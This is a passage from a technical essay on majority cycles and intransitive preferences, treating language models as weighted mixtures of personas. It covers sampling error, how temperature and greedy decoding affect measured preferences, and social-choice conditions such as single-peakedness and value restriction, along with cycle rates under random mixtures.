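Tsetlin and colleagues proved that when the true relation among three options is transitive, false cycles persist in very large samples only if all three pairs are tied. Suppose that a truly beats b. A very large sample will almost certainly show this, so a cycle would also need b to beat c and c to beat a. Each of those results is likely in a large sample only if it is true or the pair is tied. But if b at least ties c, and c at least ties a, then transitivity requires b to at least tie a, which contradicts the assumption that a beats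 b.

At any fixed sample size, however, false cycles can be even more common than with three ties. The risk is greatest when two majorities are clear and the third pair is nearly tied, with a cycle appearing if the sample majority for that pair goes the wrong way. In Tsetlin and colleagues' example from the previous section, abc has just over half the weight, and bca and cab share the rest equally. If abc has 50.2%, the model picks a over b and b over c with probability 0.751 each, and c over a with probability 0.498. The true ranking is abc. With 101 answers per pair, the first two majorities are almost certain to appear, but the third is close to a coin flip, so about 48% of samples show a cycle.

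These errors affect claims about people as well as models. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that some pairs of Tversky's gambles were similar enough to make participants indifferent or unsure. They warn that when choice probabilities are near one half, tests of weak stochastic transitivity can yield violations far too often in small samples.

### Wrong rankings without a cycle

A small sample can also show a transitive ranking that is wrong. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, measured how often this happens using eight election surveys from the United States, Germany and France. They drew 10,000 random samples at each sample size and compared the majority preferences in each sample with those in the full survey.

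In the 1996 American survey, the majority ranking was Clinton, Dole, Perot. Samples of five people gave this ranking 29% of the time and a cycle or other intransitive result about 3% of the time. The other 68% were transitive but didn't match the survey. Samples of 50 gave the same ranking as the survey 80% of the time and produced virtually no cycles.

When voters agreed more, much smaller samples could recover the majority ranking. In the 1976 German survey, 8% of respondents held the majority ranking, and samples of 500 people recovered it 65% of the time. Among French Communists in 1988, 53% shared one ranking, and samples of three people recovered it about 77% of the time. A transitive result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is right, especially when the choosers disagree.

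The low rate of cycles doesn't carry over directly to language models, because each person in these samples contributed a whole ranking, which corresponds to one persona per round. If a different respondent had answered each question about Clinton, Dole and Perot, with five answers per pair and anyone indifferent between the two candidates left out, the survey's pairwise figures imply that a cycle would appear about 13% of the time. This is roughly four times the rate that Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman found.

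### Greedy decoding is a majority vote

Decoding is the step in which the software turns the model's token probabilities into text. A setting called temperature controls how closely the choice of token follows those probabilities. At temperature 1, the software uses them unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. For an answer that consists of one of two tokens, temperature T changes the choice probability p to

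p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

If an option's choice probability p is above one half, it stays above one half at any positive temperature. Temperature therefore changes the size of the majority but not which option has it. At temperature 0, known as greedy decoding, the software always takes the more likely token, so each answer is the option that would win a majority vote of the personas, weighted by their share of the mixture.

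With the three rotated personas, greedy decoding produces a complete cycle from one answer per pair. The model picks a over b, b over c and c over a. Repeating the questions gives the same answers, so all three preferences look unanimous and the researcher can't see that some personas disagreed.

| Temperature | Probability of each step in the cycle | Chance of a cycle with one answer per pair |
|---|---|---|
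| 2 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Temperature acts on the probabilities after they are mixed. At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities add up to 2.4, although the sum for a mixture of consistent rankings can't exceed 2. A researcher who didn't account for temperature would wrongly conclude that no such mixture could have produced these figures. Measuring at temperature 1 avoids this distortion.

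Wasson and colleagues used that setting for the four models they accessed through the developers' services, and read the fifth model's token probabilities directly. Reading the probabilities removes sampling error, so a cycle in the results is a cycle in the model's choice probabilities for those exact prompts, even if those probabilities are close to one half. The two permitted answers, "1" and "2", accounted for at least 98% of the probability on average in every model. This matters for greedy decoding because the most likely token doesn't always belong to the option with the higher total probability. If a model gives 40% to one way of writing a, and 35% and 25% to two ways of writing b, greedy decoding picks a even though b has 60% in total.

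### When the model reasons first

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can settle on a persona at many points along the way. An early sentence about fairness, for example, may lead to more arguments about fairness and then to the option that a fairness-minded persona prefers. When the model reaches its answer, one option may have almost all the probability. The overall probability of choosing an option is its average probability across all the reasoning texts the model might have written, weighted by how likely each text is.

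Repeated sampling at temperature 1 still estimates this average, but greedy decoding doesn't, because it follows a single path. Suppose the reasoning opens with price 40% of the time, taste 30% and health 30%, and that price always leads to option a, while taste and health always lead to option b. Option b then has a choice probability of 60%, but greedy decoding picks a because price is the most likely opening.

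Other temperatures can also change the majority in this case, because they alter the probabilities of the openings. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the price opening rises to about 47%, so b still wins. At 0.25, it rises to about 61%, and a wins. Temperature is guaranteed to leave the majority unchanged only when the model answers immediately.

Reasoning could remove a cycle or create one. If the most likely opening of the reasoning leads to the same persona for every pair of options, greedy decoding gives that persona's ranking. If the opening varies between pairs, the answers may come from different personas and form a cycle. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and left open whether it would make choices more transitive. Chawla and colleagues included reasoning models, sampled them at their default temperatures and recorded only the final choice.

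### Pooling wordings and option orders

Researchers often combine answers to several versions of a question so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. The answers to each version then act like a separate group of voters. If one wording always elicits the ranking abc, another bca and a third cab, pooling equal numbers of answers produces a cycle that no single wording would.

Researchers may deliberately introduce personas by varying a question's wording. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings for their questions about jokes, two of which told the model that it was a professional comedian and two of which gave it no role. To check whether pooling had caused the inconsistencies they found, they repeated the analysis separately for each combination of wording and option order. For every language model and every set of questions, violations of strong stochastic transitivity still exceeded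 what their model of noise around a single ranking predicted, though the excess was very small in at least one case, Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of city populations. Pooling therefore can't fully explain the inconsistencies, but violations of this condition need not be majority cycles.

The order of the options can create a cycle even when the model has no preferences. A model that always picks the first option will choose a from "a or b", b from "b or c" and c from "c or a". More samples or a lower temperature won't remove this cycle. If the researcher asks "a or c" instead, the same model produces the ranking abc. Asking each question equally often in both orders makes every pair a tie, which correctly shows that the model has no preference.

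Real models can be very sensitive to the order in which options are presented. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the two moral violations in each question, the ranking or the pattern of transitivity violations changed in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set of questions, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Averaging over such differences can also make choices look more orderly than they were. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over six sets of moral violations and both orders. Gemini's averages were consistent with a mixture of rankings, although none of its twelve separate sets of answers was. Departures from that pattern in different directions can cancel in an average, as opposite rankings do in a mixture.

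When a researcher pools answers across versions of a question, greedy decoding and sampling can produce different majorities, even for one-token answers. Suppose there are eight versions, and the model picks a over b with probability 0.55 in five of them and 0.05 in the other three. Under greedy decoding, a wins five votes to three. Under sampling at temperature 1, a gets only about 36% of the answers, so b wins. The results differ because greedy decoding records only the more likely answer to each version, so a 55% preference for a counts as much as a 95% preference for b.

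## Which mixtures of personas cannot produce a cycle?

The net-weight condition determines whether a mixture produces a cycle, but using it requires the personas' weights or the choice probabilities. Social choice theorists have also looked for restrictions on the rankings that rule out cycles for any weights. Most of these restrictions rely on personas being deterministic, and several can fail when personas are graded.

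### Single-peaked personas

The economist Duncan Black published the best-known restriction in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making* (1948). Rankings are *single-peaked* if the options can be placed on one line so that, on each side of its favourite, every persona prefers options closer to the favourite. Personas can have different favourites, but they must share the line. A persona whose favourite is in the middle can rank an option on the left above or below one on the right.

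Suppose a user describes a rash and asks a model what it is. Four possible replies, from most cautious to boldest, are (a) advice to see a doctor, (b) a list of several possible causes, (c) the most likely cause, and (d) a firm diagnosis. Three equally weighted personas rank them abcd, bcda and cbad. All three rankings are single-peaked on the line from a to d, with peaks at a, b and c.

The median favourite, b, beats every other reply. To see why a median favourite never loses, let m be an option such that at least half the weight belongs to personas whose favourite is m or lies to its left, and at least half to personas whose favourite is m or lies to its right. Every persona whose favourite is m or lies to its left prefers m to any option further right, because that option lies further from the persona's favourite in the same direction. These personas have at least half the weight, so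 m can't lose to an option on its right. The same argument covers options on its left.

The losing options cannot form a cycle among themselves either. Take any three options and call them a, b and c in the order they appear on the line. No persona ranks b last, because a persona whose favourite is at b or to its left prefers b to c, and one whose favourite is to the right of b prefers b to a. The rankings acb and cab therefore have no weight. A cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a requires cab to outweigh its reverse, bac, and the opposite cycle requires acb to outweigh bca, so neither can occur. Longer cycles are also impossible, because each would contain a cycle of three.

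In the rash example, c also beats a and d, and a beats d, so the majority ranking is bcad. None of the three personas has this ranking. Single-peakedness guarantees a consistent majority ranking, but not that any persona holds it.

The guarantee no longer holds if a persona ranks a middle option last. Suppose the model can decline (a), give a hedged answer (b) or give a full answer (c). Personas with the rankings abc and bca are single-peaked on this line. A third persona might want a full answer but prefer declining to hedging, which gives cab. With equal weights, the three personas produce Condorcet's cycle. A cycle can occur even if the third persona is very rare, as in the earlier example with weights of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%.

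Feld and Grofman call single-peakedness an extremely strong condition. With m options, only 2^(m−1) of the m! possible rankings are single-peaked on a given line. That is four of the six rankings for three options, 16 of 120 for five, and about 1% for seven. They add that practically no political situation meets the condition for every voter and every option.

Graded personas can produce a cycle even if all their rankings are single-peaked. The two graded personas discussed earlier, with 26% and 74% of the weight, produced a cycle although their rankings, abc and cba, are both single-peaked on the line a, b, c. In the noisy-score version of the Bradley-Terry model, each option's score varies separately, so a single draw can put b last, which is not single-peaked on that line. No cycle can arise if each persona instead ranks options by their distance from a point on the line and only that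 point varies from draw to draw, because every draw then gives a single-peaked ranking.

### Value restriction

Amartya Sen generalized Black's condition in *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (1966). *Value restriction* requires every set of three options to contain one that no persona ranks best, one that no persona ranks middle, or one that no persona ranks worst. Single-peaked preferences meet this requirement because no persona ranks the middle option of any three on the line worst.

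*A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions* (Elsholtz and List, 2005) shows why the condition prevents cycles. The six rankings of three options divide into two sets of rotated orders. One contains abc, bca and cab, and the other contains acb, cba and bac. A cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a needs all three rankings from the first set, because each must have more weight than its reverse. The opposite cycle needs all three from the second set.

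Within each set, every option takes first, middle and last place exactly once. A rule such as "a is never best" therefore removes one ranking from each set, which rules out both cycles. The table lists the two rankings that each possible rule removes.

| Option | Never best | Never middle | Never worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | abc, acb | cab, bac | bca, cba |
| b | bca, bac | abc, cba | cab, acb |
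| c | cab, cba | bca, acb | abc, bac |

The nine cells cover every way to remove one ranking from each set of rotated orders, so value restriction holds exactly when each set is missing at least one ranking.

The "never worst" column describes single-peaked rankings of three options. In the "never best" column, the rankings are *single-caved*, meaning each persona has a least favourite point on a shared line and likes options more the further they are from it. For example, every persona might rank either a full answer or a refusal above a vague reply. The "never middle" column covers polarizing options. If one of three poems is full of swearing, each persona might rank it either first or last.

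Different sets of three options can satisfy different rules. Feld and Grofman give an example with three voters whose rankings are abced, abdec and acdeb. These rankings are not single-peaked on any line, because b, c and d each come last among those three for one voter. But they are value restricted. Option a is always first, so it is never worst in any set that contains it. Option b is never in the middle of a set that contains b but not a, and c is never in the middle of the remaining set, {c, d, e}. The majority ranking is abcde, which again is not the ranking of any voter.

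Sen's original theorem requires an odd number of voters who aren't indifferent among all three options, which prevents ties when rankings are strict. Persona weights are not whole numbers of voters, so the corresponding requirement is that no choice probability is exactly one half. Ties can't produce a majority cycle under value restriction, however. If a beats b and b beats c, then a could tie with or lose to c only if all three rotated orders were present. Value restriction rules that out, so a must beat c.

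Mixtures with ties can still violate weak stochastic transitivity. The earlier mixture, with half the weight on abc and half on cab, does so even though it satisfies value restriction, since option b is never best. *Choosing subsets* (Regenwetter and Grofman, 1998) restates Sen's theorem for probability distributions over rankings without making an exception for this case, although a later theorem in the same paper does.

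In 1969, Amartya Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik examined further conditions that matter when voters can be indifferent between options. One of them, limited agreement, requires that every set of three contains a pair on which no two voters have opposite preferences. For personas with strict rankings, this is a special case of value restriction. If every persona ranks a above b, then b is never best in a set that contains both. A mixture therefore can't cycle if its personas all agree on at least one pair in every set of three.

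Elsholtz and List suggest that value restriction is probably the most general condition for preventing cycles that depends only on which rankings occur, not on how many voters hold them. This is certainly true for persona mixtures, where the weights can take any values. If all three rankings in a rotated set can occur, giving each a weight close to one third produces a cycle, so a condition that ignores the weights must exclude at least one ranking from each set.

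Graded personas rarely satisfy value restriction. In the noisy-score version, a single Bradley-Terry persona can produce any of the six rankings of three options, however strong its preferences are. We therefore cannot rule out a cycle just because every persona's underlying ranking puts b first or second.

### Personas that differ in one trait

A mixture also avoids cycles if its personas' rankings are *single-crossing*. This means the personas can be ordered so that, for every pair of options, those who prefer one option all come before those who prefer the other. Paul Rothstein introduced the condition as order restriction in *Order restricted preferences and majority rule* (1990), and Joshua Gans and Michael Smart studied it in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences* (1996).

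This pattern arises when personas differ in only one trait, t, and the trait affects their scores linearly:

score of an option = s(option) + t × r(option).

Here s is the part of the score that all personas share, and r measures how strongly the trait affects the option's score. The gap between a and b is s(a) − s(b) + t × (r(a) − r(b)). This gap is linear in t, so it can change sign at most once. If it does, all personas on one side of that point prefer a, and those on the other side prefer b.

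The persona with the median trait decides every comparison. Suppose it prefers a to b. Any personas that prefer b are all on the same side of the median value of t, so the median persona and every persona on the other side prefer a. Together, these personas have at least half the weight. The majority relation is therefore the median persona's ranking, apart from possible ties.

For example, suppose a user asks for comments on a weak short story. The model can praise it (a), write a mixed review (b) or criticize it harshly (c). The trait t is how much a persona values frankness, and r is 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. The shared scores are 3, 2.6 and 1.2.

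| Persona | t | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | abc |
| Balanced | 1 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | bca |
| Frank | 2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.2 | cba |

If the personas have equal weights, the majority ranking is bca, which is the balanced persona's ranking. The same is true for any weights that leave the balanced persona as the median.

A second trait can create a cycle. Suppose the frank persona, unlike the other two, also dislikes mixed reviews and takes two points off option b. Its score for b falls to 2.6 and its ranking changes from cba to cab. The personas now have the three rotated orders, which produce a cycle if the weights are equal.

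These personas can't be arranged in a single-crossing row. Their orders are rotated, so each persona disagrees with both of the others about one pair. Whichever persona is in the middle would therefore differ from both neighbors on that pair. The same argument shows that the three personas in the rash example are not single-crossing. For example, only cbad places c above b, and only bcda places d above a. Without single-crossing, a single-peaked mixture can have a majority ranking that none of its personas holds.

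Conversely, single-crossing rankings don't have to be single-peaked. In the row abc, acb, cab, cba, each pair of options switches order once, but every option comes last for some persona. This mixture is single-caved because b is never best. A single-crossing mixture can't contain all three rankings from a rotated set, so it always satisfies value restriction.

In *Behavioural social choice*, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues construct a majority cycle over three gambles from three people who differ in two traits. Gamble A pays $73 with a 90% chance and $90.50 otherwise, B pays $20 with an 85% chance and $385 otherwise, and C pays $65 with an 85% chance and $130 otherwise. All three people follow cumulative prospect theory, a model of risky choice, but they differ in how they distort probabilities and in how quickly the value of extra money levels off for them. With the paper's parameter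 values, they rank the gambles ABC, BCA and CAB, so a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The cycle matches the predictions of a different theory, the priority heuristic, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time. None of the three people chose as the heuristic predicts. A researcher who saw only the majority choices would therefore favour the wrong theory of how these people choose.

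The median persona does not always decide the result if personas are graded. The two graded personas with weights of 26% and 74% differ in one trait, t, which is 4 for the first and −0.5 for the second. Their scores are 2t for a, t for b and 0 for c. The median persona is the second, whose ranking is cba, but the mixture produces a cycle.

This happens because the average and the median of the trait t favour opposite rankings. The average is 0.67, which favours abc, while the median favours cba. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens as gaps grow, so the average decides between options with almost the same r, while the median decides between options whose r differs greatly. Here a beats b and b beats c, as the average favours, but c beats a, as the median favours.

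### Several traits with a symmetric distribution

Personas can differ in several traits without producing a cycle if each trait affects the scores linearly, as before, and the traits are distributed symmetrically about a central persona. An option's score is then s plus a term for each trait. Symmetry means that every persona has a mirror image with the same weight on the opposite side of the centre. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to several traits, is symmetric in this sense.

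Scores are linear, so the score gaps between a and b for a persona and its mirror image average to the central persona's gap. If the central persona prefers a, at least one member of every mirrored pair must too, so a wins at least half the time. The majority relation therefore follows the central persona's ranking, apart from ties. This holds even when the central persona has no weight, as in a continuous Gaussian distribution.

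For a Gaussian distribution, let D be the central persona's gap between a and b, and let σ be the standard deviation of that gap across personas. Then

p(a,b) = Φ(D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Since Φ is above one half exactly when D is positive, a beats b exactly when the central persona prefers a.

The choice probabilities can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose that, for the central persona, a scores one point above b and b scores one point above c. If the gap between a and b has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the gap between b and c varies independently with a standard deviation of 4, then a beats b with probability 0.98 and b beats c with probability 0.60, but a beats c with probability only 0.69. With Gaussian traits, p(a,c) can fall below the larger of the other two probabilities, but not below the smaller one.

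The same reasoning applies to personas that prefer the option closest to their ideal point in a space of traits. The squared distance between a persona's ideal point and an option contains a term that depends only on the persona. This term cancels when we subtract the squared distances for two options, so the difference is linear in the persona's ideal point.

Symmetry also rules out cycles for graded personas. Suppose the central persona prefers a by a gap of D, while one persona's gap is D + e and its mirror image's gap is D − e. If D − e is negative, the mirror image prefers b, but by a smaller gap than the first persona prefers a. If both personas use the same formula to turn gaps into probabilities, the first favours a more strongly than the second favours b. The earlier result that two equally weighted Bradley-Terry personas can't produce a cycle is the simplest case, since any two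 equally weighted personas are symmetric about their midpoint.

Mirror-image personas must also be equally consistent, as the earlier cycle between two equally weighted personas with different rates of coin flipping showed.

A few separate clusters of similar size are often asymmetric. Two equal clusters of the same shape can mirror each other, as can four at the corners of a square, but three at the corners of a triangle can't. Suppose three equal clusters are centred on personas with the rankings abc, bca and cab, each with a gap of one point between neighbouring options. With no variation within clusters, each majority in the cycle is two thirds. If the gap between any two options varies within each cluster with a standard deviation of one point, each majority falls to about 0.57. With a standard deviation of three points, it falls to about 0.505.

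The cycle persists in this example because the average persona is exactly indifferent among the three options. With a standard deviation of three points, an average advantage of only 0.04 points for a over c would end it. As the clusters spread out, they merge into an almost symmetric distribution, and a small average preference can then decide the ranking.

Cycles can be much more extensive if the options fill the whole space of traits. In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976), Richard McKelvey proved that if voters prefer the policy closest to their own position and no policy is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result to a broader class of preferences in *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978), although Jeffrey Banks later corrected some of the proofs.

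A mixture of personas may have no unbeaten option. This happens, for example, when three equally weighted personas have ideal points that form a triangle. Any option off the straight line through two of the ideal points loses to the nearest point on that line, which is closer to both personas' ideal points. An unbeaten option would therefore have to lie on all three such lines, but those three lines never meet at a single point.

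The McKelvey-Schofield results concern a continuous space of policies. A researcher who tests a language model usually offers a fixed list of jokes, answers or moral violations, and the majority relation on that list may be transitive even if a cycle exists elsewhere in the space. For example, if all the listed options lie on one straight line, personas that prefer closer options have single-peaked preferences over the list, however many traits they differ in, so their majority preferences can't form a cycle.

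### When the excluded rankings have some weight

Value restriction and single-peakedness are fragile conditions because they require the excluded rankings to have exactly zero weight. Ordinary sampling gives unlikely answers a small probability, so a researcher can rarely be sure that a language model will never give an excluded ranking.

A small exception often doesn't change the majority relation, though. Suppose a mixture satisfies value restriction except for personas with a total weight of ε, and every majority among the remaining personas is at least p. The exceptional personas can't reverse any of these majorities if (1 − ε) × p is above one half. This requires p to be above about 0.526 if they have 5% of the weight, and above 0.625 if they have 20%.

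Regenwetter and colleagues argue that conditions such as value restriction mainly identify when a cycle can't be ruled out and don't measure how serious the risk is. An earlier study of voters by Regenwetter and colleagues, on value restriction and preference majority, found transitive majorities in four American election surveys even though all four violated value restriction.

Regenwetter and Grofman addressed the problem in 1998 by applying the restriction to net weights. *Net value restriction* requires that, in every set of three options, some option is never best, never middle or never worst in the rankings with positive net weight. A ranking that breaks this rule can still occur, as long as its reverse has at least as much weight.

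Suppose a model answers with the weights in the first column of this table. Only the rankings acb and cab are not single-peaked on the line a, b, c, and together they have 15% of the weight.

| Ranking | Original weight | Weight after shifting 15 points from bac to cab |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 30% | 30% |
| cba | 15% | 15% |
| bca | 20% | 20% |
| acb | 5% | 5% |
| bac | 20% | 5% |
| cab | 10% | 25% |

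In the original mixture, bca outweighs acb and bac outweighs cab. The rankings with positive net weight are abc, bca and bac. None of them ranks b last, so net value restriction holds. The majority ranking is bac. After the shift, cab outweighs bac, so the rankings with positive net weight are abc, bca and cab, and the mixture produces a cycle with majorities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.60.

Spanjaard and Weng similarly relax single-peakedness, requiring only that some set of single-peaked rankings has the same pairwise margins as the actual rankings. The original mixture in the table meets this condition because all three rankings with positive net weight are single-peaked on the same line.

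A mixture that violates net value restriction is still transitive if it has a *net preference majority*, meaning that one positive net weight exceeds the others combined. For example, if abc, bca and cab have net weights of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.15, the majority ranking is abc.

Feld and Grofman's proof that these two cases cover all transitive majorities missed some ties. Regenwetter and Grofman's version includes them. If one net weight equals the sum of the other two, a can beat b and b can beat c while a and c tie. This majority preference is intransitive, though it contains no cycle.

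One election at the Mathematical Association of America shows the advantage of using net weights. Voters could approve any number of three candidates. Regenwetter and Grofman used a model of approval voting to infer the voters' rankings, and estimated that at least 14% of voters ranked each candidate first, at least 14% second, and at least 14% third. The estimated rankings therefore violate value restriction, but they satisfy net value restriction.

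The approvals were compatible with a range of ranking distributions. In all of them, two of the candidates beat the third, one with probability between 0.55 and 0.70 and the other between 0.67 and 0.81. A cycle was therefore impossible, although the data did not establish which of the two would win a direct vote between them.

Net weights also make it possible to apply these conditions to graded personas. For any three options, the choice probabilities determine the net weights through

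net weight of abc = p(a,b) + p(b,c) − 1,

net weight of bca = p(b,c) + p(c,a) − 1,

net weight of cab = p(c,a) + p(a,b) − 1.

If a ranking's net weight is negative, the reverse ranking's net weight is positive. For example, a Bradley-Terry persona with the ranking abc and gaps of one point chooses a over b and b over c with probability 0.73 each, and c over a with probability 0.12. It acts like a mixture with net weights of about 0.46 for abc, 0.15 for acb and 0.15 for bac. Option a is never worst in these three rankings, so the persona satisfies net value restriction.

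A mixture of personas that each satisfy net value restriction may not satisfy it, because their net weights are added together. In the earlier example with weights of 26% and 74%, each persona satisfies the condition on its own, but the mixture doesn't.

Some personas may be indifferent between options. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2002), in *A general concept of majority rule*, show how to translate such preferences into net weights on strict rankings without changing any pairwise margin. A persona that ranks a first and is indifferent between b and c counts as half an abc persona and half an acb persona. A persona that prefers a to b but is indifferent between c and either of them counts as half abc and half cab.

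The translation matters because net value restriction and net preference majority are exact tests only for strict rankings. After the translation, the mixture has a transitive strict majority relation exactly when every set of three options passes at least one of the two tests.

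## How often do random mixtures of preference orders produce cycles?

Conditions such as value restriction identify mixtures that cannot produce a cycle, but a mixture that fails them may still give transitive majority preferences. One way to gauge the risk is to calculate the probability that a randomly drawn mixture produces a cycle. This probability depends on which rankings are allowed, how the weights are drawn and how many options there are.

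The standard benchmark is *impartial culture*, in which each voter's ranking is an independent draw from all possible rankings, each equally likely. For a language model, the voters correspond to equally weighted deterministic personas whose preferences are independent of one another. Social choice theorists widely regard impartial culture as unrealistic, but it provides a baseline for comparing other assumptions.

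### Equally weighted personas

If three personas each rank three options at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only when the personas hold the rankings abc, bca and cab, one each, or the reverses of those three. There are six ways to assign each set of rankings to the personas, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, which is 1/18 or about 5.6%.

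Embar and Zeilberger (2022) counted the cyclic combinations for larger groups. With five voters there are 540 out of 7,776, or 6.9%, and with seven there are 21,000 out of 279,936, or 7.5%. As the number of voters grows, the rate approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877.

Georges-Théodule Guilbaud published this limit in a 1952 paper. English-speaking authors cited the paper mainly for this number, according to Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*.

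The 1/4 in the formula is the rate for three independent coin flips. The second term arises because each voter has a consistent ranking. Of the six possible rankings, abc contains both of the cycle's first two steps, a over b and b over c, cba contains neither, and the other four contain exactly one. The correlation between the two steps is therefore (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3, so a voter who supports one is less likely to support the other. The same holds for the other two pairs of steps.

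When many voters' preferences are added up, the three margins approximately follow a three-dimensional bell curve with these same correlations. If the curve is centred on zero, the chance that all three margins are positive is 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of the arcsines of the correlations. This gives 0.0439 for each direction of the cycle, a total of 0.0877. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) calculates that each of the six rankings has a probability of about 0.152, more than three times that of either cycle.

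The figures above are for odd numbers of voters, which rule out ties. Four equally weighted personas cannot produce a majority cycle over three options. Each of the cycle's three steps would need votes from at least three personas, or nine votes in total, but a ranking can support at most two of the steps, so four personas can supply only eight.

### Unequal weights

Personas are unlikely to have exactly equal weights. Suppose that a mixture has K personas and that every possible set of K weights is equally likely. A particular persona then has more than half the weight with probability 1/2^(K−1). Two personas can't both have more than half, so the chance that none does is

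1 − K/2^(K−1).

Three personas can produce a cycle only if none of them has more than half the weight, which has a probability of 1/4 when the weights are random. The exact weights don't otherwise matter, because any two of the personas then form a majority. Their rankings must also form a cycle, which has a probability of 1/18, so three random personas with random weights produce a cycle in 1/72 of cases, or about 1.4%.

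With four personas, a cycle requires three of them to have rotated orders, while the fourth can have any order. If the fourth shares an order with one of the others, as in 72 of the 1,296 combinations, random weights produce a cycle a quarter of the time. If it has the reverse of one of their orders, as in 144 combinations, the chance is one eighth, because the persona it opposes must also outweigh it. Overall, 1/36 of four-persona mixtures produce a cycle.

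| Personas with random rankings of three options | Cycle rate, equal weights | Cycle rate, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Very many | 8.8% | 8.8% |

With three or five personas, random weights produce cycles less often than equal weights do, because one persona often outweighs all the others combined. With very many personas this almost never happens, and the rate of cycles approaches the same limit as with equal weights.

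A different benchmark fixes the rankings and makes only the weights random. A mixture of all six rankings of three options produces a cycle 1/16 of the time (6.25%) if every possible set of weights is equally likely. Tsetlin and colleagues quote this figure from earlier research on large elections in which every possible tally of rankings is equally likely. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) found about 6% by simulation in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*.

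Under the net-weight condition, a cycle occurs when the three net weights have the same sign and none is larger in size than half their total. A researcher can draw the six original weights by taking six independent numbers from an exponential distribution and dividing each by their total. The difference between two such numbers is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the three net weights have the same sign with probability 1/4. The size of each difference also follows an exponential distribution, whatever its sign. The three sizes, divided by their own total, therefore behave like three random weights, and the probability that none exceeds half the total is also 1/4. Because the sizes don't depend on the signs, the probability of a cycle is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

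The rate also depends on how the random weights are drawn. If each of the six weights is instead drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, the rate is 11/120, or about 9.2%. Weights drawn this way are less likely to give one ranking a surplus over its reverse that is much larger than the surpluses in the other two pairs. These percentages don't predict whether a particular model's mixture will produce a cycle.

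### How the rate grows with the number of options

With more than three options, researchers usually calculate how often there is no *overall winner*, an option that beats every other one (a Condorcet winner in social choice theory). Harrison-Trainor collects the following probabilities under impartial culture.

| Options | No overall winner, three voters | No overall winner, very many voters |
|---|---|---|
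| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 36.9% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |

With ten options and very many voters, there is no overall winner 48.9% of the time. In *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, Sauermann (2022) determined how the chance of an overall winner changes as the number of options grows and the number of voters stays fixed. For three voters and a large number n of options, the chance is about 2.78/√n, or about 9% with 1,000 options.

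If no pair is tied and there is no overall winner, there must be a cycle. From any option, we can move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on, and because the list is finite, we must eventually return to an option already visited. A cycle can also occur when there is an overall winner. For example, option d might beat a, b and c while those three form a cycle. With four or more options, cycles are therefore more common than the table suggests.

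Counting *cyclic triples*, the sets of three options whose majorities form a cycle, is more informative than checking whether there is an overall winner. A list of 50 options contains 19,600 sets of three. Under impartial culture, each persona ranks the three options in a set at random, so with very many personas an average of 8.77% of the sets, or about 1,720, are cyclic. With three equally weighted personas, the average is 19,600/18, or about 1,089. If a coin flip decided every majority, the average would be 4,900.

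If there are no ties, the number of cyclic triples can be calculated from each option's number of wins. Each transitive triple contains exactly one option that beats the other two, and an option with w wins beats both of the others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Adding this up over all the options gives the number of transitive triples, and the rest are cyclic. With 50 options, the number of cyclic triples is highest when half the options have 25 wins and half have 24. There are then 14,400 transitive triples and 5,200 cyclic ones, which is only slightly more cyclic triples than the average when a coin flip decides each pair.

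By contrast, finding "at least one cycle" in a long list is not very informative, because random rankings usually produce one. Under impartial culture, a persona's rankings of non-overlapping sets of three options are independent. A list of 50 options can be divided into 16 such sets, with two options left over. With very many personas, the chance that none of the 16 is cyclic is 0.9123 to the power of 16, or about 23%. These sets alone therefore give about a 77% chance of at least one cycle, and the list contains thousands of other sets of three that could also be cyclic.

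A single reversed majority can also create many cyclic triples. Suppose the majorities among 50 options follow a ranking, except that the last option beats the first. Each of the 48 options in between then forms a cycle with those two, even though the ranking matches 1,224 of the 1,225 pairwise majorities. If the reversed pair were neighbours in the ranking, there would be no cycle. A researcher should therefore report both the share of cyclic triples and the smallest number of majorities that would have to be reversed to produce a ranking.

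### Why agreement lowers the rate

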